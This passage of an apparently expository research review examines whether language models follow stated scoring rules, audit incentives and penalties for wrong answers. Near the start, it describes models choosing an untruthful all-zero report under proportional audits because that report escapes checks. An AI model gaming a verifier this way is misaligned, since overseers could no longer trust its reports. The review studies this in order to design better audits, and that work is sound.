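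Their example is a hiring question for a job that requires punctuality. Candidate A, a 28-year-old White man, is on time and has worked in the field for three years. Candidate B, a 35-year-old Black woman, has two more years of experience but arrives five minutes late. The model answers that A is more likely to be hired. Changing "White man" to "Asian woman" does not change the answer, so identity has an influence of 0. Removing the punctuality requirement changes the answer to B, so the job requirements have an influence of 1. The wording of the question also has an influence of 1, while lateness and qualifications have none.

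Checking every factor takes many queries, so a verifier that can make only a few might concentrate on the factors that the model rates highest. The incentive to tell the truth then fails, because a model that rates every factor 0 is not checked and loses nothing.

In Zhang and colleagues' hiring example, silence does only as well as an accurate report. Every influence is exactly 0 or 1, so an accurate report also loses nothing when the verifier checks it. Silence is strictly better when some influences lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that changing the job requirements flips the answer half the time, and that changing the wording does too. Three trials cannot produce a frequency of exactly one half, so even an accurate rating of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.083, whenever the verifier checks it.

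If the verifier checks one of the five factors, chosen in proportion to the model's ratings, the truthful report has an expected loss of 0.083 and the all-zero report has an expected loss of 0. If the verifier instead picks the factor at random, with the same scoring formula, the expected loss is 0.033 for the truthful report and 0.133 for the all-zero report. The truthful report does better under random checks because the model can't make a factor less likely to be checked by rating it low.

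Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving part of the budget for random checks. On almost all of their test questions, reserving 10% was enough to make telling the truth score better than staying silent. The half-and-half example needs about 45%.

The same thing happens whenever a report has another consequence that the forecaster cares about. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyzes a forecaster who earns a strictly proper score and also wants permission to act, which depends on the report. Suppose the score is quadratic, permission requires a report of at least 0.8, and permission is worth as much to the forecaster as a 0.04 reduction in expected loss. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 should report 0.8, because this adds only 0.01 to the expected loss. At a credence of 0.55, reporting 0.8 would add 0.0625, which is more than permission is worth, so the best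 report is 0.55.

The two options are equally good at a credence of 0.6. A verifier who wants to give permission only above 0.6 can therefore set the bar at 0.8, and if forecasters optimize, exactly those with credences above 0.6 will get permission. Problems of this kind, like the lopsided rule described earlier, would make good comprehension tests.

### Reading payoffs and deriving them

Zhang and colleagues tested five models, three versions of Alibaba's Qwen and two of DeepSeek's V4, on their two audit rules. For each question, a model saw several possible reports. One was truthful, one rated everything 0, one rated everything high, one gave every factor the same rating, and the others were mixtures. The prompt described either checks in proportion to the ratings or checks at a fixed rate, and set the goal of maximizing expected reward.

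In one condition, the prompt also showed the expected reward beside every option, and the models almost always chose the all-zero report under proportional checks and the truthful report under fixed checks. With only the verbal description, they adapted to the audit rule much less and chose the truthful report far less often.

The first result shows little about whether models can work out the best report, because the prompt with printed rewards told the model to pick the option with the highest reward. Finding the largest number in a short list requires no understanding of audits or scores. The result does show that the models were willing to choose an untruthful report when they could see that it earned a higher reward, so an aversion to lying is unlikely to explain the second result. Healy and Kagel's students mostly reported truthfully when exaggerating would have earned them more, but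 nobody had shown them that it would.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the second result that current models do not reliably derive such incentives on their own. That may be right, but the result has two other possible explanations. One is that the models may not have known which report was truthful. To know that, a model has to know how changing parts of the question would change its own answer, and the published prompt template does not give these effects. If the options appeared as bare lists of numbers, a model could understand the audit rule and still choose the wrong list.

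It is plausible that the models didn't know this, since their ordinary ratings were often poor. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the ratings scored an average of 0.965 on arithmetic problems but only 0.458 on yes-or-no questions that require common sense.

The verbal description also omits the noise from using only three trials, and describes the verifier as comparing ratings with the true effects. Without that noise, an accurate report and an all-zero report are equally good under proportional checks. A model unsure of the true effects still has good reason to rate everything 0, and the prompt makes this nearly explicit by stating that factors rated 0 are essentially never checked. But a model confident in its ratings could reasonably report them. The required reply was an option number and one short sentence of explanation, which left no room to work through any of this in the visible answer.

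Models can also find the best report by trial and error. In a longer game, Zhang and colleagues told the models after each of 20 rounds what the checks had revealed and how many points they had earned. The two strongest models soon began rating more of the influential factors 0 under proportional checks than under fixed ones, and the difference lasted. Models can learn this way without working out the best report in advance, and Zhang and colleagues treat the result only as evidence about the direction of the effect.

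Models do better with procedures that economists have written about for decades. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), models took part in simulated matching markets. Without any hint in the prompt, they named specific procedures in their reasoning and mentioned the strategies that are best whatever the other participants do. They also misreported their preferences extensively under the Boston mechanism, where schools first admit students who ranked them first, so an honest ranking can be a mistake.

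This is good evidence that models can know the best action from a description of the rules. But textbooks cover these procedures and their best strategies at length, so the models may have remembered the answer rather than derived it. Auctions are weak tests of derivation for the same reason. Economists have known since 1961 that bidding one's true value is optimal in the kind of auction that *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) uses. Zhang and colleagues' audit rule is much less familiar, which could partly explain why models handled it worse.

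### A bet with nothing to win

An earlier experiment avoids the problem of not knowing what a model believes. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions and stated the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In the most extreme setting, a wrong answer lost 1 point, while a correct answer or a refusal earned 0. If a model's probability of being correct is p, answering has an expected score of −(1 − p), which is below zero unless the model is certain. Refusing is therefore never worse than answering, and a model can work this out without estimating its confidence.

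Answering was justified only if a model was certain, yet on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. They had little reason to be certain, since their scores when they could not refuse imply that they got only about 37% to 57% of these questions right. The study covered six models, all from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also made the opposite mistake, refusing some questions even when a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one lost nothing, so that even a blind guess was worth making.

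Wu and colleagues then replaced the questions with a blind pick among four options, such as boxes or doors, keeping the same payoffs and phrasing the gamble in 100 different ways. With nothing to gain and 1 point to lose, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. When the odds favored playing, they were also mostly closer to the ideal of never refusing than with the questions, though less consistently.

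This looks a lot like a comprehension–behavior gap, since the models could handle the payoffs alone but not when they came with a question. But because the gamble is itself a choice, it shows only that the models could pick the better option, not that they could explain why it was better. Also, nobody can be certain which of four identical boxes is the right one, whereas a badly overconfident model might be certain of its answer to a physics question. Overconfidence would have to be extreme to explain refusal rates this low, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

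Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the models had each necessary skill but failed to combine them. To test this, they split the task into three separate prompts, in which the model answered the question, estimated its confidence, and then decided whether to submit the answer given the payoffs. They compared this with a single prompt that walked the model through the same steps, and with a prompt that only stated the payoffs.

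Here are the average scores of the six models when a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one lost 8, which puts the break-even threshold at about 0.89:

| Prompt | Medical exam questions | General knowledge questions | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payoffs stated, no refusals | −0.619 | −0.412 | −3.661 |
| Payoffs stated | −0.573 | −0.361 | −3.471 |
| One prompt with three steps | −0.600 | −0.389 | −3.434 |
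| Three separate prompts | −0.162 | 0.012 | −1.312 |

Separate prompts helped a great deal, but the single stepwise prompt gave nearly the same results as stating the payoffs alone. A model that refused every question would have scored 0, higher than all but one of the averages in the table.

Part of the gain from separate prompts also came just from greater caution. When a correct answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 1, even a random guess gained a quarter of a point on average, so models should have answered every question. Separate prompts lowered the average score on the science questions there from 0.341 to 0.304 (as a share of the maximum). GPT-4o mini's score fell by more than half, from 0.254 to 0.118.

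Wu and colleagues trace the advantage of separate prompts to the last step, where models more often calculated an expected value. In one sample reply, a model starts from a confidence of 0.95, calculates 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55, and correctly decides to answer. In another, with the same confidence and payoffs, a model does no calculation and concludes that the potential loss outweighs the potential gain. Listing the steps in one prompt did not reliably get models to do the arithmetic. When the last step had its own prompt, the answer and confidence were already settled, so the problem was much closer to the plain gamble.

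Sun and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to give better probabilities of severe hail. They measured expected loss as a share of the largest possible loss. The training cut the loss due to inaccurate probabilities by 12.5 percentage points. But when the model decided whether to issue hail warnings in a fresh conversation, its total loss fell by only 2.4 points. The loss fell by 11.1 points when the model decided in the same conversation, with its own probability still in view.

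### Expected values in newer models

Much of this arithmetic is now routine for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that the reasoning models they tested still needed separate prompts, but newer ones do much better. On Sun and colleagues' simplest tables, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made the optimal decision at all nine thresholds, as did Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning.

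Harder tables lead to worse probability estimates, which say nothing about whether a model can apply the payoffs. Sun and colleagues therefore calculate separately how much expected loss a model adds by deciding differently from what its own reported probability implies. With three features per case, the added loss, again as a share of the largest possible loss, was:

| Model | Little or no reasoning | Medium or high reasoning |
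|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Reasoning all but eliminated the added loss, and the two Claude models had almost none even without it. But the prompt made the task easier by listing the cost of each kind of error and telling the models to choose the label with the lower expected cost. They had to do the calculation but not work out which one was needed.

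*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) also reports a difference between reasoning and conversational models, in choices between gambles with stated odds. A standard psychological model of risky choice fitted three reasoning models closely, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00, and four conversational models less closely, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.87. This is weaker evidence than Sun and colleagues' results, because choices can follow a regular pattern without maximizing expected value.

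Models may also calculate an expected value and then choose something else. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a model that follows expected value should take it over 9 sure tokens and be indifferent at 10. In this design, that gives an estimated switching point of about 9.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Earlier models came closer to the expected-value answer when they could write out their reasoning before choosing.

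Older models departed from expected value more often when the gamble came with a story, such as a choice between two crop varieties or two pension funds. Mikaelson and colleagues had two AI judges read 13,538 replies in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value. Most of the models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies, and the figure was rarely wrong. The share was lower for GPT-5.6 (62%), GPT-4o (52%) and Llama 3.3 (31%). The older models generally did the calculation, then chose against the result because of details in the story. Newer models more often ignored the story. Among the GPT family's replies that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% to 93%.

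Not all of these replies are failures to act on a known optimum. In one of the stories, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 managed a pension fund for teachers and had to choose between a certain return of 6% and an even chance of 12% or 2%. It noted that the gamble had the higher expected return, at 7%, but chose the certain 6% because a shortfall would hurt retirees. Nobody had told it to maximize the expected return, and many human fund managers would agree with the choice. In some of the stories, the models' choices changed considerably when an added sentence made maximizing the quantity the explicit goal. Scoring rules leave less room for such judgments, because the goal is to get the best score.

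Even for plain gambles, a model that does well at one size of stakes may do worse at another. GPT-5.6 Sol, the full-size version of the model, was indifferent to risk when about $10 was at stake, but at $10 million it accepted a sure amount about 8% below the gamble's expected value. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted about 5% below expected value at $10 and about 15% below at $10 million. All of these gambles had even odds, so they required only the simplest kind of calculation.

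### What "can derive" should mean

With time to reason, then, current models can calculate the expected value of a few stated options and choose the best one almost without error. Deriving the best report under a scoring rule takes one more step, because the model has to find where the expected loss is smallest over a continuous range of reports. For the lopsided rule, which triples the quadratic loss when the event happens, that means taking one derivative and solving a linear equation. A current reasoning model can very likely do this when asked.

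It is much less clear whether a model would work out the best report without being asked. Zhang and colleagues described the rule to models and told them to maximize their reward, but the models still adapted far less than when the calculation had been done for them. So it is safest to use "can derive" narrowly, to mean that a model gives the optimal report when asked for it directly and given the rule, a probability and room to reason. The claim should also be specific to a model and its settings. GPT-5.5 without reasoning made errors in applying payoffs that it did not make with medium reasoning, so passing a comprehension test in one setting is little evidence that it would pass in the other.

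The missing experiment could use the lopsided rule and an urn with seven red balls and three blue ones. In one conversation, the experimenter would ask the model which report on red has the lowest expected loss. The correct answer is 0.875. In another, the experimenter would give the model the same urn and rule, tell it to minimize its expected loss, and ask for its report. A model that answers 0.875 in the first and reports 0.7 in the second has a comprehension–behavior gap.

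## Stated penalties and the decision to answer or abstain

Experiments that let a model decline a question are much more common than those with a full scoring rule. They are only indirect evidence about scoring rules, but they show whether a model behaves differently when the payoffs in its prompt change.

Much of the recent work responds to a proposal in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues. They argue that models confidently state falsehoods partly because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

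"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests penalize errors and state the penalty in the prompt, as some school and university entrance exams have done. The prompt instructs the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). With this penalty, answering and abstaining have the same expected score when the probability of being correct is t.

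The 2025 text lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3. A prompt that uses the printed number is inconsistent, because a penalty of 2 puts the break-even threshold at 2/3. Under the stated threshold, a model that is 70% sure would have to abstain, although answering has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1.

### Four frontier models

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reward abstentions instead of penalizing errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version, so the best decision is the same. With p = 0.7 and t = 0.75, answering earns 0.70 points on average and abstaining earns 0.75. Dividing the difference of 0.05 by 1 − t, or 0.25, gives 0.2,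 which is the average loss from answering under a penalty of 3.

Kalai and colleagues tried this wording in February 2026 on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. (The documentation for their code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) The models answered 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test, at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, they abstained more each time the threshold rose.

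Stating the rule also improved their scores. The table shows average scores when a wrong answer loses 1 point:

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, two answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For the last column, each model answered the question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not.

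At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, though, all four models had negative scores when they answered only once. They would have done better by abstaining on every question, which scores 0. Under a penalty of L, a model that answers a share q of the questions and gets a share a of those right scores q[a − (1 − a)L]. This is negative exactly when a is below L/(1 + L). So at the 0.9 threshold, each model was wrong on more than a tenth of the questions it answered.

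Kalai and colleagues take the negative scores as a sign of strong overconfidence. A model that applies the rule perfectly to an inflated estimate would score badly, but so would a model with a good estimate that becomes only a little more cautious when the threshold rises a lot. The scores are not enough to distinguish these two cases. Comparing two answers raised the score at every penalty, as the last column of the table shows. This suggests that a model's own answers contained information about its reliability that it did not fully use when making a single decision.

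A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, shows a clearer sign of a usable confidence estimate. With no rule in the prompt, it declined 63.2% of the questions, answered 16.0% correctly and got 20.8% wrong. When the prompt said never to abstain, it declined only 1.5%, answered 21.8% correctly and got 76.7% wrong. Answering nearly everything raised its correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and its errors by 55.9, so the questions it had declined were mostly ones it would have got wrong. It also almost always followed the instruction, but "never abstain" is easy to follow because it doesn't require comparing a probability with a threshold.

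### Penalties up to 100

Wang and colleagues found that models barely responded to the stakes. In January 2026, they tested ten models with penalties from 0.1 to 100, asking for a stated confidence as well as a decision to answer or abstain. The questions came from a set of school mathematics problems and two much harder sets, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Stated confidence stayed nearly flat as the penalty rose, as it should, since the penalty gives no information about whether an answer is correct. But the models also rarely abstained, even at penalties where they should have declined most of the hard questions.

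Wang and colleagues then applied the optimal rule themselves, answering only when a model's stated confidence exceeded the break-even threshold. The table shows the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Wang and colleagues scale the scores by the size of the penalty, so getting every question wrong gives about −1 and always abstaining gives 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Score with own decisions | Score with optimal rule |
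|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 15% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.772 | 27% | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.847 | 18% | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 0.761 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
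| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.875 | 37% | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| Qwen3-Next with reasoning | 0.935 | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 0.506. With a penalty of 10, answering breaks even at a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. At a confidence of 0.506, the expected score for answering is 0.506 − 0.494 × 10, or about −4.4 points. Yet only 19% of the model's decisions were right given its stated confidence.

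When GPT-5-nano made the wrong decision, its stated confidence was on average about 0.46 away from the threshold. Wang and colleagues report an average distance of 0.368 over all decisions, counting the distance as zero when the decision was right, and about 81% of the decisions were wrong. Applying the rule to the same stated confidences would have raised the score from −0.688 to −0.004, eliminating almost the whole loss.

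For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rule recovers only 0.313 and leaves a loss of 0.462, because the model's stated confidence was often above the threshold when its answer was wrong. More of its decisions fit its stated confidence than any other model's, but this doesn't show better judgment, because the higher a model's stated confidence, the more often that confidence justifies answering. None of the ten models would have done better than always abstaining, even with the optimal rule.

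Wang and colleagues also explicitly told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain, but abstention rates and losses hardly changed. They conclude that the models have a deep-seated habit of answering and that unclear instructions were not the problem. But the added instruction did not name a threshold, whereas Kalai and colleagues' prompt did, so their models did not have to work it out from a penalty. Kalai and colleagues also used larger models and different questions. Any of these differences could explain why their models responded to the prompt and Wang and colleagues' models did not.

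### One line in the prompt

A model can abstain more often without following the stated rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that to follow a stated threshold, a model must have a way to abstain, have a usable estimate of its probability of being correct, and compare that probability with the threshold. A prompt that only makes it easier to abstain can raise the abstention rate without affecting the estimate or the comparison.

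Moon's main tests, published in November 2026, used four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three stages of its later training. Moon gave them trivia questions with Kalai and colleagues' rule at different thresholds. Half of the prompts also told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

Average abstention rates on 500 questions were:

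| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. A higher threshold should lead to more abstention, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

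A lack of room to abstain more can't be the main explanation, although a model that already abstains 93% of the time has little room. Moon also tested eight other open models, and four of them abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions with the line and a threshold in the prompt. Their abstention still rose by at most 3.4 points.

Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Stating the rule as a loss of 3 points for an error produced 24%, and adding a request for a reply of a few words to the rule produced 9%. Telling models they could say "I don't know", without giving a threshold, produced 55%. Naming abstention as an option therefore seems to have a strong effect, and restricting the length of the reply doesn't seem to. Moon's extra line does both, so the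 experiment can't fully separate their effects.

How a prompt frames the payoffs may matter as well. According to Moon's summary, *I-CALM* (2026), by Zong and colleagues, found that models' choices about which questions to answer were far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Some of this difference would be rational, because an ideal decision maker would also respond more to a point of reward than to a point of penalty. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns R and a wrong answer loses L, the break-even threshold is (R + L)/(1 + L). With R = 0 and L = 1, the threshold is 0.5. Adding 0.5 to R raises it to 0.75, as does adding 2 to L.

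Moon's results seem to conflict with this. The reward for abstaining is what Kalai and colleagues call the threshold, and Moon's models barely responded when it rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Moon suggests that both findings could hold if models respond to whether abstaining earns anything but not much to how much it earns.

### Decisions that no fixed belief allows

Moon also checked each question for reversals, in which a model abstains at one threshold but answers at a higher one, even though no single credence justifies both choices.

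Without the extra line, such reversals affected 13.5% of the questions on average, ranging from 1.4% to 40.1% across model versions. These figures give only a rough failure rate. They depend on what counts as an abstention, since many replies expressed uncertainty without plainly declining to answer. A stated threshold might also change a model's confidence in its answer, and some reversals may be noise.

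With the extra line, only 0.2% to 7.6% of the questions had reversals, which makes the constant abstention harder to interpret. The released version of OLMo 3 abstained on almost everything at every threshold, and its decisions fit a belief below 0.5 on 483 of the 500 questions. When Moon made it answer those questions, it got 32% right. At that accuracy, a model that could not distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones would be right to abstain on all of them at a threshold of 0.5. So OLMo 3 might have followed the rule with poor estimates of which answers were correct, or it might have ignored the rule and abstained whenever the prompt offered the option.

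### Supplying the probability

To separate these explanations, Moon gave the models the probability that their answers were correct. For each of 50 questions, each model saw its own earlier answer, a stated probability that it was correct (such as 70%), and the rule. It then chose whether to give the answer or abstain.

When the supplied probability is between the two thresholds (60%, 70%, 80% or 85%), a model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. At 20%, 40% and 95%, the right decision is the same under both thresholds. Moon calculated how much a model's probability of giving the answer fell as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9. The measure is the average fall where the decision should change minus the average fall where it should stay the same. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0.

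The 12 versions averaged 0.037. Because the measure assumes a sharp switch, Moon also calculated the score for a model with the right thresholds but a gradual response. For one such response the score was 0.22, and the small models were well below that too.

Some models may not have treated the probability supplied in the prompt as correct. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave it about as much weight as their own assessment of the answer. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the supplied probability, so its low score is better evidence that it failed to apply the threshold, although Moon cautions that there could be other causes.

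The models did better when Moon removed the question and answer, leaving only an unspecified quiz question with a stated chance of being correct. The average rose to 0.182, and the range for the versions of Tulu 3 rose from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. Wu and colleagues' models likewise handled a plain gamble better than the same gamble attached to a question. These results look like a gap between comprehension and behavior, but choosing the right option in an abstract problem doesn't by itself show comprehension, and Tulu 3's tendency to question the supplied number could explain part of the difference.

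Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, applied the threshold fairly well when the prompt supplied the probabilities, scoring 0.46 and 0.31 on a smaller set of 20 questions. But when they had to decide whether to answer, with the extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Either they had no usable estimate of how likely their own answers were to be correct, or they had one and did not use it.

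### Whether small models have a usable estimate

Moon looked for such an estimate by asking the main models, in a new conversation, whether their answer to a question was true or false, and recording the probability they gave to "true". Used as is, this probability was a poor guide to whether to answer. For the released OLMo 3, answering whenever the probability exceeded 0.75 scored well below always abstaining.

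The number became more useful after Moon recalibrated it, using other questions from the same collection with known answers to estimate how often a given value went with a correct answer. With the thresholds applied to the recalibrated number, 46% of the questions were answered at 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, 71% of the answers were correct. The models had answered only 7% of the questions at that threshold when given the extra line in the prompt, so they abstained on many questions worth answering. At 0.75, the recalibrated rule had no clear advantage over the models' own decisions.

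The recalibration did not always carry over to other questions. Moon fitted it on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another at a threshold of 0.75, then did the same with the collections swapped. In one of the two directions, the result scored worse than always abstaining. The small models therefore had some information about which answers were better, but no reliable probability to compare with the threshold. Even if they had applied the rule perfectly, they would have needed outside correction to benefit from it.

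### Teaching a model to follow thresholds

In another experiment, Moon trained the released OLMo 3 on 2,276 questions to follow the stated rule at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, using recalibrated estimates to decide when it should answer. After training, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose from 0.5, as it should have: 31% at 0.5, 4% at 0.6, 1% at 0.75 and none at 0.9. But at 0.3, where it should have answered more questions than at 0.5, it answered only 17%.

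The new behavior was also fragile. When Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, the share of questions answered at 0.75 rose from 1% to more than 93%. A request for brevity is no reason to be less cautious, so the model had probably learned to abstain when a prompt looked like its training prompts.

Training on four thresholds instead of two worked better. The model answered 64% of the questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and reversals fell from 14.6% of the questions to 0.1%. Moon still counts this as a failure by the criterion set beforehand, mainly because the model's decisions did not match the training rule closely enough. Matching that rule is a stricter requirement than following the threshold. The more serious problem is that asking for brevity again made the model answer 93% of the questions.

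Moon's first training method worked better with another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training, the model's average score rose from −0.054 to 0.088, where always abstaining scores 0. Moon also cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues, in which a single model trained with the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it, while models that were each trained for one penalty did well at high penalties. It seems easier to teach a model one level of caution than to teach it to adjust its caution to the penalty in the prompt.

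All of these results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the most detailed results come from models with 3 to 8 billion. Size may matter a lot. With Kalai and colleagues' wording, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.33 points above constant abstention, while all 12 small versions scored below it. On questions similar to those in the frontier case study, the small models lost points at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, as the frontier models had, but unlike the frontier models they did not abstain detectably more at the higher threshold.

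### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

Abstention is related to confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They first had four models answer without the option to abstain, and measured each model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option, recalibrated on other questions. They then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option and a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry.

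OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, mostly those where its confidence had been low. A rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or subject did.

Kumaran and colleagues then intervened inside Google's Gemma 3 27B. They compared the model's internal activity on 25 questions where it was confident with its activity on 25 where it was not, and pushed its activity on new questions in either direction along the difference. The model abstained on 28.2% of the questions without any push, 66.5% when pushed toward low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed toward high confidence.

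This is strong evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it is less clear whether that something is confidence. Kumaran and colleagues define a confident case as one where the model gave its best answer a much higher probability than the option to abstain, so the direction they found may represent an inclination to abstain as well as confidence in the answer. The same problem affects their estimate that about two thirds of the effect came from a shift in confidence, because they measure that shift partly by the probability of abstaining.

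In the final experiment, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence affected its decisions about as strongly as the threshold did. But it did not compare the two as instructed. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a formula to its decisions, which predicts that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was 1.8c − 97.6, where c is its confidence in percent. At a confidence of 80%, that threshold is about 46%, but it should have been 80%. At a confidence of 60%, it is about 10%.

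Unlike Wang and colleagues' models, which were far too bold, GPT-4o was far too cautious. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that followed the instruction would never abstain at that threshold. Part of the reason may be that the prompt described abstaining as asking an oracle for advice, which sounds like a way to get the right answer.

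Whether a model abstained in this study also depended on the prompt's wording. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o rarely got Gemma to abstain until the threshold was very high, so Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They also left a Llama model out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. Their findings describe how confidence affects abstention when the model and prompt are ones that abstain often, but do not show that a model will start to abstain because a penalty makes it worthwhile.

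### Which questions and how many

Most of these findings are compatible if a model's confidence largely determines which questions it declines, while its general tendencies and the wording of the prompt largely determine how many. GPT-4o declined the questions it was least confident about, but it declined far too many. Wang and colleagues' models declined almost none. The four models that Kumaran and colleagues analyzed abstained at rates from 27% to 82%, even though all four received the same questions and the same invitation to abstain. The stated payoffs changed the abstention rate somewhat in larger models and hardly at all in Moon's small ones.

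A model can therefore lose points because it lacks a good estimate of its chance of being correct, or because it has one but doesn't compare it properly with the threshold. The total score doesn't show which, but applying the optimal rule to the model's own estimates helps to separate the two. Doing so removed nearly all of GPT-5-nano's loss, so the comparison was its main problem. It removed less than half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's loss, so the estimate was the larger problem for that model. Moon's small models appear to have had both problems, since their decisions did not depend on the threshold even when they were given the probability, and their own estimates needed recalibrating.

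This test assumes that stated confidence is the estimate a model would act on, which is uncertain. In all four of Kumaran and colleagues' models, stated confidence and the probability of the chosen option each helped predict abstention beyond what the other did. The two measures were only weakly related, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence therefore does not fully determine the decision, and a model whose decisions do not seem to follow it may be acting partly on something else.

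These experiments also don't show that the models knew the right decision. Kalai and colleagues' wording includes the probability below which the model should abstain, so the model doesn't have to derive the threshold. It does have to when the prompt gives only the penalty, and an experimenter could easily check whether it can by asking how sure one must be to answer when an error loses 10 points. A model that replies "about 91%", states a confidence of 50% and answers anyway would be a much clearer case of a comprehension–behavior gap than any of those above.

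The most recent frontier models in these studies are the four that Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026, and newer ones may do better. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning nearly always followed its own reported probabilities, but the prompt told it to minimize expected cost. A question with a stated penalty doesn't tell the model to make this calculation, and it also lets the model give an answer that might be right.

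## Whether the scoring rule changes the reported probability

An experimenter can name a scoring rule in the prompt, ask the model for a probability, and see whether the number differs from the one it gives when no rule is mentioned. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, did this with medical questions. (The study has also appeared as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*.)

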